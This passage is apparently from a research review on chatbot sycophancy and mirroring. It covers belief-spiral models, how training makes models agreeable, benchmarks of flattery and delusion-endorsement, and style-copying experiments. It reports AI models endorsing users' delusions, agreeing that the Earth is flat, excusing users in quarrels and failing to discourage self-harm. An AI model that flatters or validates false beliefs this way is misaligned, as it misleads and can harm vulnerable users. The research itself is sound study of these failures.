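A chatbot can mislead even a user who knows it may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion in economics, in which a prosecutor who controls what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits how often this can happen. If a user starts at even odds and has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, she will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy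 she thought possible. The high rates in the simulations therefore depend on misplaced trust. Both simulated users are "ideal Bayesians" in the sense that they calculate correctly, but the naive user starts with a wrong assumption about the chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is right about scale, but it doesn't justify applying the model's percentages to real users, because those percentages depend on a starting belief, a threshold and a strength of evidence that Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They report that changing these values alters the overall rates but not the pattern across conditions.

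### A worked example

This example uses simpler, invented numbers. The man whose sister didn't answer his text thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that she despises him. He describes incidents to a chatbot one at a time and asks whether each fits this suspicion. An honest chatbot would say yes with probability 2/3 if she despises him and 1/3 if she doesn't, so each yes should double his odds.

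Now suppose he expects half the replies to be automatic agreement. The chance of a yes is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 if she despises him, and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if she doesn't. The ratio is 1.25, so each yes should raise his odds that she despises him by only a quarter.

| Confirming replies so far | Odds if he trusts every reply | Odds if he expects half to be automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 1 (20%) | 0.25 to 1 (20%) |
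| 1 | 0.5 to 1 (33%) | 0.31 to 1 (24%) |
| 2 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 0.39 to 1 (28%) |
| 3 | 2 to 1 (67%) | 0.49 to 1 (33%) |
| 4 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 0.61 to 1 (38%) |
| 5 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 0.76 to 1 (43%) |

After five replies the trusting user is nearly sure that his sister is fond enough of him, and even the sceptical one thinks it more likely than not. But if this chatbot agrees with everything, its replies were not evidence, and both men should have stayed at 20%. The sceptic more than doubled his confidence because he underestimated how agreeable the chatbot was.

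A sceptic who expects flattery should also give a no more weight than a yes, because automatic agreement never produces a no. A single no halves the sceptic's odds, which cancels about three yeses.

### Certainty without learning

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model picks the most flattering claim it can find. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a milder form of sycophancy. Their user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot offers examples of what the world would look like if that hypothesis were true. The user treats these examples as independent evidence.

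Averaged over users and replies, belief in each hypothesis provably stays exactly where it was before the conversation, but individual users become more and more certain. If 1,000 people each start out 20% sure that a sister despises them, and each voices a suspicion in proportion to that belief, then in the long run about 200 end up convinced that she does and about 800 that she doesn't. The average is still 20%, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no effect from the chatbot.

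Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle, in which players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each round, players stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received a new example from an AI. When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% of players found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the AI instead gave random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points, presumably because random examples often contradicted wrong guesses.

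That fits the theory well, though one comparison was weaker than the theory suggests. Players discovered the rule more often when the AI deliberately gave examples against their guess than when it gave examples in favour of it (14.1% versus 8.4%), but the gap could be due to chance. The puzzle is also very different from a family quarrel, because people have little reason to mind being wrong about even numbers, and every example the AI was told to give obeyed the true rule.

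### Feedback between a biased user and a changing chatbot

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot, and call the process bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, whose training rewarded replies that people liked, validates it. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and comes back with a stronger version. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation history, which now contains more suspicion, so its replies become more suspicious too.

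This theory doesn't depend on the user being rational. Dohnány and colleagues assume that people overweight evidence for what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions, and attribute human qualities to chatbots. They expect the loop to be strongest in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in isolated people, who have fewer chances to check their ideas with others. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot has a fixed tendency to agree and reacts only to the user's latest opinion, whereas in this theory its replies drift as the conversation goes on.

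They illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations in which copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both user and chatbot. The users had different levels of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Every conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

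Paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the reverse effect was slightly larger (0.450). The analysis controlled for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own earlier paranoia. This is weak evidence about people because the "user" was a language model instructed to act paranoid, and language models tend to produce text similar to what they are given. The simulation does support the chatbot's half of the loop, in which the user's paranoia makes the chatbot's replies more paranoid, as Dohnány and colleagues say.

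Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a two-way model to real messages from 19 people whose conversations had spiralled into delusion. In the model, each delusional message increases delusion in later messages, and this effect fades with time. A version in which chatbots influenced users fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, halving in about half a turn. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which took about two and a half turns to halve. If this is right, a chatbot can sustain a false belief by staying consistent with itself, a pathway that the Bayesian models don't include. Mehta and colleagues caution that finding that one message predicts another doesn't prove causation.

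A model from physics treats the loop as a tipping point. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a user's belief H is the logarithm of her odds, so that zero means undecided. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where the second term is her own tendency to return to indecision, and *a* is the strength of the chatbot's echoing multiplied by her love of flattery. If *a* is below 2r, any lean dies away. If *a* is above it, the slightest lean grows until she settles on one side. With r = 0.5, for example, a value of 0.9 brings her back to 50%, while 1.5 leaves her about 83% sure of one answer or the other. Strong and genuine outside evidence can still pull her across.

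The model multiplies echoing by love of flattery, so a user who is indifferent to flattery is immune however much the chatbot echoes her. Chandra and colleagues' naive user spirals despite having no love of flattery. The two models therefore differ on which users are at risk, and neither contains data that would show which is right.

### What the models leave out

Most of these simulated users have nobody else to talk to, whereas real users have friends who disagree with them. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out that friends also get tired or irritated and eventually drop the subject, which a chatbot need not do. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) put their users into a social network where each person is drawn towards the views of their contacts. A few well-connected "teachers" who learned the truth could pull the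 rest out of a shared false belief, though this doesn't help someone who has stopped seeing friends. The result is also partly built into the model, since the teachers ignore everyone else's opinion and move towards the truth at a steady speed.

The models also have no term for users getting bored with praise or having learned to discount it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) describe a model in which users expect flattery and discount it, so that even slanted advice leaves them better informed. In their experiment, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, then chose with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it moved people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to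 be more sycophantic weakened this effect without reversing it, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

This is the best evidence so far that agreement doesn't necessarily entrench a belief, but it is a limited guide to the effects of companions. The chatbot had relevant facts about investing, but it would have only the user's side of a family quarrel. A single session also can't show whether people tire of praise over months or come to depend on it.

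Finally, Chandra and colleagues keep π constant throughout a conversation, but companies revise their chatbots and chatbots adapt to their users. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by P. Gallacher in which a chatbot is rewarded for satisfying the user, so it becomes more sycophantic and the spiral speeds up. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, find a reason for sycophancy that doesn't require users to enjoy it. They consider a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who sometimes check the answers. If users check at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating answers away from what users believe. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, it does best by shifting some answers towards what they already believe. For example, a man might demand proof when the chatbot suggests that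 his sister was busy, but not when it agrees that she despises him, which gives the company a reason to make the chatbot agree.

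## Tests of how much AI models mirror their users

In the mathematical models, a chatbot's tendency to agree is a number the researcher picks. Real chatbots acquire this tendency in training, and it varies with the instructions, conversation history and stored notes that accompany each message. Researchers measure it by sending the same messages to several models and counting the replies that agree with the user, flatter them or accept their premises.

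### How training makes a model agreeable

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good replies. In preference training, it learns from raters' choices between two replies to the same request. People commonly attribute sycophancy to preference training, reasoning that raters like to hear that they are right.

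Preference data slightly favor replies that validate the user. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice. Of the preferred replies, 38% validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Raters showed no significant preference for replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. On ELEPHANT's questions, one of the models, Tülu 3, scored 47.5% after pre-training, 74.5% after instruction tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Across the three models and three different tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average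 of 4.2 points. After pre-training, the models already accepted users' framing, and they abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than at any later stage.

Yang and colleagues then searched the training data for the source. They showed each model a user's opinion followed by an answer that agreed with it or one that didn't, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity:

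v = average of (activity with the agreeing answer − activity with the disagreeing answer)

Adding a multiple of v to the activity of a model called SmolLM3 raised its sycophancy from 23 to about 50 on a 100-point scale, so v does affect the behaviour. The effect on one of the other models was close to zero. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated v. Instruction-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the three models, but were 7 to 43 times as numerous. The datasets that scored highest all came from instruction tuning, and those involving personas tended to score above the rest. That may matter for AI companions, since many of them are personas.

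This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, so a small model may learn raters' preferences indirectly. The three models are also far smaller than the ones most people talk to.

Training for engagement may also lead companion products to mirror their users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can train a companion to maximise engagement, as the makers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly did. The paper hypothesises that such targets, and commercial incentives generally, produce harmful traits in companions, but leaves this for others to test.

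### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer can make a companion sound kind without changing anything else about it. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping their content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

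The warm versions were wrong more often, and the gap depended on what else the user had written.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

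In one illustration, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, but the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest one. Their general abilities were therefore largely intact, but they used their knowledge less reliably in conversation.

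These models learned to acknowledge users' feelings but became worse at disputing their factual claims. This may be partly because of how Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth. Their rewriting instructions included "validating language" alongside empathy and informality, so a model trained on the rewritten replies was partly trained to affirm users, even if every fact in those replies was correct. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had weaker and less consistent effects. The five models are now old (all date from 2024), and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making a model warm would have this drawback.

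### Conversation history and stored memory

Most tests of sycophancy send a model one message from a stranger. A companion may have months of conversation to draw on, and many chatbots keep a memory profile, a short summary of what the user has revealed. Jain and colleagues used real conversations to test what difference this context makes.

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at US colleges, roughly balanced by gender and politics. For two weeks, the students asked their ordinary questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. Each sent about 90 queries, on everything from coursework to cooking and stress. The researchers then gave these chat histories to several models and set them two tasks.

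For the first task, personal advice, the researchers adapted ten posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. In all ten, voters had blamed the poster. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority view of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

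| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

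With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly three quarters of its replies, up from under a third. Oddly, this summary had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the conversations did not. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about a user from the effect of that instruction. Jain and colleagues also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies don't give researchers access to the ones in their products.

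Another result suggests that some of the increase isn't mirroring at all. The researchers gave the models long histories made of unrelated, computer-generated conversations, which contained nothing about the user. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. A long history seems to make some models more lenient whatever it contains. (The Llama figures are the least reliable, since many of the long histories made that model produce gibberish and the researchers had to leave those out.)

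The second task measured viewpoint mirroring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes, once with the student's history and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their own politics. They also rated how accurately the model had guessed their politics from their conversations.

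History alone made no significant difference. Explanations moved towards a student's views only where the model had guessed those views correctly, and a very accurate guess was associated with a shift of between a quarter and half a point compared with no guess. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so some of the link could come from people who readily recognise themselves in whatever they read. But the result makes sense, because a model can't slant an explanation towards political views it hasn't detected. It can excuse someone in a quarrel without knowing their views, since nearly everyone would like to be in the right.

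### Comparing chatbots with people

A sycophancy rate means little without something to compare it with, because people flatter each other too. ELEPHANT uses human replies as its baseline. Cheng and colleagues took the idea of "face" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it for the self-image that people try to keep up in company. They counted a reply as socially sycophantic if it protected the user's face in one of four ways, and for three of these they calculated

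score = share of model replies that do it − share of human replies that do it

On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the average results for 11 models were as follows.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoiding clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The human replies came from strangers online, who often wrote only a blunt line or two. A close friend or a therapist would presumably validate more than 22% of the time, so the gap between chatbots and good friends could be much smaller than the 50-point gap between chatbots and forum users. The framing result is more informative because the strangers also accepted the user's premises 60% of the time, which suggests that viewpoint mirroring is common in human advice and that chatbots do more of it.

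The fourth measure tests whether a model sides with whoever tells the story, and it doesn't depend on how warm people are. Cheng and colleagues took quarrels in which Reddit users had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. They asked each model who was at fault in both versions. In 48% of the quarrels, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, and one of the Llama models in 68%.

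This comes close to the test for an echo, which varies only the user's opinion and holds the facts fixed, but here the facts vary somewhat too. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. A fair-minded reader who heard only one side might sympathise with whoever was telling it. Some of the 48% may reflect retellings that left out damning details, as real users' accounts of their quarrels also do.

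### Newer models and consumer apps

Newer scores have superseded those 2025 ELEPHANT results for the main commercial chatbots. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran parts of the test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model once through the programming interface researchers normally use and once through the public website.

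| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies, programming interface | Sycophantic replies, public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These averages combine all four behaviours, and some of the separate results are more extreme. DeepSeek sided with both parties to a quarrel in 82% of cases through the programming interface but 43% on its website. Companies add instructions to the public versions, often to make them friendlier, which might explain the higher scores for three of the four. Klem and Peters could not see those instructions, so this is a guess. Their results suggest that tests run through the programming interface, as nearly all are, often understate the sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

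Neither set of scores covers Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, which were among the leading models by the end of 2026. A score for one product goes out of date within months. Comparisons of the same model with and without something, such as a memory profile, probably remain valid longer because they identify a cause, although GPT 5.1 shows that the same cause may not affect a newer model.

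The ranking of models also depends on the test. Gemini models were the most sycophantic on SycEval, which checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. This makes it hard to choose a realistic value of π for the model of Chandra and colleagues, since a chatbot may have one value for arithmetic and a very different one for family quarrels.

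### Tests with delusional users

Agreement is most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality, and several groups have built tests for that case, most of which use simulated users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yeung and colleagues used a fully simulated benchmark and found that many models confirmed delusions.

The simulations differ in how the user behaves. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used 30 prewritten messages, one for each day of a month, in which a stressed and sleepless man goes from having odd experiences to psychosis. It tested 15 models on the same messages in late 2025. (Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day instead of replying.) With a fixed script, every model gets the same test, but the man gets worse no matter how well the chatbot answers him.

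Other researchers have a second language model play the user, so that the user can react to the chatbot's replies. One simulated user in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) keeps asking the chatbot to say that nobody is watching him, while avoiding any evidence that might settle the matter. A chatbot could fail this test even though each reassurance would be true, because endless reassurance may keep the fear going.

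A simulated user may not behave like a real one. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated a sample of simulated messages, one at a time, to check that they conveyed the intended distress and delusions. Their ratings show that individual messages are realistic enough to recognise, but not that a patient would continue the conversation in the same way. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which built its simulated users from Reddit posts, stresses that its score tracks delusion-related language and not belief.

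Moore and colleagues used the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots, rather than simulating users. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly with GPT-4o, in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and replayed them to newer models. For each user message, they gave the new model the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own reply. GPT-5.1 checked these replies for 16 kinds of behaviour.

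The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86% of their replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Not all of that difference looks like progress. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50%, because they had picked out the moments when the chatbots had done worst. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 16% with that 50%. Other models improved less or not at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 64%, and one version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. Size and release date did not reliably predict how a model behaved, either. Claude Opus 4.7 used relationship-building language, such as expressions of romantic attachment, in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

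Chatbots behaved worse when conversation histories were longer. With 350 earlier messages added, failures to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 points, even after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, which Mehta and colleagues found important, therefore probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Tests that stop after a few messages will miss this effect, which matters because the people at greatest risk tend to have very long conversations.

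These figures are approximate. The judging method agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The replay also keeps the user's original messages, however the new model replies. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a man's belief that he has been chosen for a mission, the next message in the test is still the one he wrote after GPT-4o encouraged him. The test therefore can't show whether the better reply would have calmed him, angered him or sent him to a more agreeable chatbot.

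These tests all have the same gap, because they measure a chatbot's replies and not how those replies affect the reader. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes sycophancy as an output failure that may lead to psychological harm, not as a harm in itself. A user told that he was right to stop speaking to his sister might believe it, dismiss it, or notice the flattery and trust the chatbot less. To find out which, researchers have to show people such replies, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* after auditing 11 models.

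## Experiments on chatbots and robots that copy a user's style

People tend to like strangers who discreetly copy them, and some designers expect people to like machines that do the same. Style is the easiest kind of mirroring to study by itself, because a chatbot can copy it without committing to any view. Copying style also seems to influence opinions less than other kinds of mirroring do. In an experiment on agreement, Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier style ("I'm here for you") affected how people saw the AI but didn't change their social judgments. Experiments on style are therefore mainly evidence about rapport with the machine.

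### A chatbot that adapted to its users

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 US adults chat for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot that ran on a small OpenAI model. Half of them, chosen at random, got a version with a fixed style, instructed to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The other half got a version that adapted its style to theirs. None of them knew which version they had. The adaptive version repeated three steps throughout the conversation.

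1. Software counted the function words in the user's last five messages.
2. It translated these counts into an instruction in ordinary English, for example to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone.
3. It added the instruction to the chatbot's prompt, and the chatbot wrote its next reply.

Users of the adaptive version were less satisfied (d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation) and found it less personal and less humanlike. They also thought it adapted to them less, rating its adaptiveness 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for the fixed version. Rapport, trust, engagement and the sense of another presence did not differ significantly.

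Brandt and Wang tested seven main outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, but the clearest result, for satisfaction, had a p-value of 0.009. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adapting didn't help than that it did harm.

### Why adapting may have failed

To check how closely each chatbot matched its user, Brandt and Wang applied a version of the language style matching formula, 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), to each turn and averaged it over nine kinds of function word. When messages are short, this score can vary widely even if few people would say the user's style had changed. If a user types "so tired today", which has no articles, and 6% of the words in the reply are articles, the score for articles is 1 − 6/6, or zero. If she types "such a tiring day" instead and the reply is the same, a quarter of her words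 are articles and the score is 1 − 19/31, or about 0.39.

By the objective measure, the two chatbots matched their users about equally well when averaged over whole conversations. The adaptive chatbot did better on this measure only in that its matching declined more slowly over time than the fixed-style chatbot's.

Brandt and Wang suggest that the chatbot's shifting style made it seem incoherent, as if it kept stepping out of character, though they call this explanation exploratory. Their questionnaire asked whether the chatbot had used a consistent style, which would have been a direct check, but they don't report the answers.

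Another possibility is that the fixed chatbot was already mirroring people. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that language models strongly adapt their style to the conversation by default. If Kagami did this too, the experiment compared ordinary mirroring with and without an extra instruction, which would explain why average matching was the same.

The extra instruction may also have described the user poorly. Someone who drops articles because she is typing quickly doesn't necessarily want a chummy companion. A chatbot that responds to her word counts by becoming "casual" could go too far and seem less personal, even if it stayed casual for the whole conversation. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing two chatbots that match people equally well on average, one that changes style suddenly and one that changes gradually.

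### Designing the companion's appearance

The same experiment varied the chatbot's picture. One group saw no picture, another chose from a gallery of seven animals, and a third described a character, such as an owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw. People who designed a picture reported more rapport than people who chose one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so choosing from the gallery may have lowered rapport as much as designing a picture raised it. People who chose from the gallery were also more likely to spend the conversation talking about the AI.

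Designing the companion's appearance didn't make people feel less rapport with it. This is at most weak evidence against Jessica Benjamin's argument that recognition from someone we control can't satisfy us, because a picture is a small part of a companion and ten minutes is too short for anyone to tire of being in control.

### An earlier voice assistant

An earlier experiment on style matching had a more encouraging result, though only for some users. In *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019), 30 people talked to a voice assistant for an average of 18 minutes about their hobbies, films and a trip to London. For half, the assistant chose from ten possible replies, favouring those closest to the user's pronoun use, repetition and sentence length. It also adjusted its pitch, volume and speed to follow the user's.

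Overall, matching the user's style did not significantly affect how much people trusted the assistant or how they rated the interaction. Hoegen and colleagues then divided the participants into two groups described by the linguist Deborah Tannen: "high consideration" speakers, who pause more and leave other people room to speak, and "high involvement" speakers, who talk faster and louder and often overlap with others. High consideration speakers trusted the matching assistant more than the ordinary one (4.56 versus 3.6), while high involvement speakers trusted both about equally (about 4.3).

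This comparison among considerate speakers involved nine people with the matching assistant and five with the ordinary one. The test of whether the effect of matching depended on the user's style was also not significant (p = 0.079). Such a dependence is plausible, since people who adjust to others may notice when someone adjusts to them, but testing it would require a much larger experiment.

The assistant also predates today's chatbots and had faults they mostly lack, such as replying before people had finished their sentences. Hoegen and colleagues warned that matching can make such faults worse. If a bad answer irritates a user into speaking sharply, the assistant copies the sharp tone and irritates the user more. Fonagy and Gergely described a similar effect in a mother whose frightened face makes her baby more afraid.

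Hoegen and colleagues averaged a user's style over five utterances to prevent sudden changes. Brandt and Wang's chatbot also analyzed five messages at a time, so if its style still changed suddenly, a likely cause is the way it turned word counts into instructions. A small change in the counts could have switched the instruction from "formal" to "casual".

People usually copy each other, but with chatbots the copying may be more one-sided, at least at first. *Mind the Style* (2026) found little sign that people picked up the style of a chatbot that helped them with a short navigation task. Their messages did not become friendlier, more direct or wordier to match it.

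### Chatbots that pose as the user

A chatbot can go beyond copying its user's style and pretend to be the user. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such "self-clones" for mental health support and tested them with 180 people, excluding anyone in severe difficulty. The idea comes partly from Gestalt therapy, where a client may speak to an empty chair as if it held another person or a part of themselves.

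The researchers had each participant spend about eight minutes helping a chatbot that played a friend full of self-doubt, to learn how that participant supports others. They chose this task because people often give wiser advice to others than to themselves. Sixty participants then talked to a clone that copied their wording and tone. Another sixty talked to a clone that also copied their way of helping, based on how much they had used advice, compliments and sympathy. Both clones spoke as the participant's future self, who had already come through the present trouble. The remaining sixty talked to Sam, a generic counsellor that took the same approach but was given only their names.

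After about ten minutes, participants rated their engagement, which covered how well the chatbot suited their goals and how connected to it they felt. They also rated how believable the clone was as their future self, and their ratings fell into two groups.

| Chatbot and user's reaction | People | Average engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 60 | 23.4 |
| Either clone, all users | 120 | 22.4 |
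| Clone of style, believable | 29 | 25.0 |
| Clone of style and support, believable | 35 | 25.3 |
| Either clone, not believable | 56 | 19.3 (calculated from the other rows) |

Taken together, the clones did no better than the counsellor. They did better only among the 64 people who rated them at least 3 out of 5 for believability. Copying a person's way of helping added no significant benefit over copying their style.

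Shirvani and colleagues conclude that clones engage people who believe in them. But they compared the most receptive clone users with all of the counsellor's users. Someone who can accept a chatbot as his future self might also have got on well with the counsellor, and participants who liked AI did report more engagement. A fairer test would measure people's readiness to believe before the experiment, then compare receptive people who got a clone with receptive people who got the counsellor.

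The participants' comments help explain why so many rejected their clones. Some clones didn't know about events in the user's life. Others were too kind to be recognisable, and one participant wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." The researchers had deliberately made the clones wiser and more positive than their users, because an exact copy of a user's inner voice might repeat the user's self-criticism. People with a low opinion of themselves are among those the clones are meant to help, but they may find such a clone the hardest to accept.

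Some people who accepted the clone said they trusted its advice because they would have said the same thing. One wrote, "I do give the best advice after all!" This is a form of viewpoint mirroring, and its value depends on how good the person's habits are. A participant who always tells friends to avoid confrontation could hear the same advice from his clone and take it as confirmation.

Ten weeks later, 66 of the clone users had a second conversation, and their engagement had hardly changed (21.7, compared with 22.0 the first time). They had started at about the same level as clone users in general, so the people who returned weren't just the most enthusiastic. This suggests that the first result wasn't only due to novelty, although two conversations can't show how people would feel after using a clone every day. The experiment also didn't measure mental health as an outcome, so it can't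 show whether higher engagement improves it.

### Robots that copy movement

Robots can copy posture, gestures and facial expressions as well as speech. *Body Movement Mirroring and Synchrony in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stoeva, Kriegler and Gelautz, 2024) reviews both system studies, which test how well a robot senses and reproduces movement, and user studies, which test how people respond. The two are connected because a robot that copies people clumsily may put them off, regardless of how they feel about being copied.

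*Let's be friends!* (Pasternak, Wu and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Laurel Riek and colleagues in which participants talked to a robotic chimpanzee that copied all their head gestures, only their nods, or nothing. Their ratings of the robot didn't differ significantly across the three conditions, but a few participants complained that its movements were jerky. In another experiment, Hasumoto and colleagues built a robot that swayed along with its conversation partner. Copying could help rapport when it is subtle but damage it when it is noticeable. If this holds generally, a robot has to copy people well enough to affect them without their noticing.

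Niewiadomski and colleagues used an on-screen character instead of a robot. The character returned people's smiles, smiled at random, or didn't smile. People telling it a story felt more at ease and more listened to when it returned their smiles than when it smiled at random. The benefit therefore depended on the smiles responding to what the person did, which fits Gergely and Watson's theory that infants learn from displays that depend on their own behaviour.

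Copying may also work without a humanlike body. In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), Bartkowski and colleagues found that people trusted a non-humanoid robot more when it synchronised its movements with theirs. Pasternak and colleagues tested a service robot with an animated face that mirrored its users' expressions. All the participants preferred it with mirroring on, but there were only three, all from the researchers' own laboratory.

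### Robots that copy speech

Most research on robots that copy speech comes from education, where designers hope that rapport will help students learn. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019), 86 children aged three to eight spent about 20 minutes with Tega, a furry robot that a researcher partly controlled. Tega talked about pictures, told a story containing unfamiliar words and asked the child to retell it. With some children, Tega matched their speaking rate, pitch, volume and exuberance. Some children also heard a backstory in which Tega had trouble hearing and needed practice.

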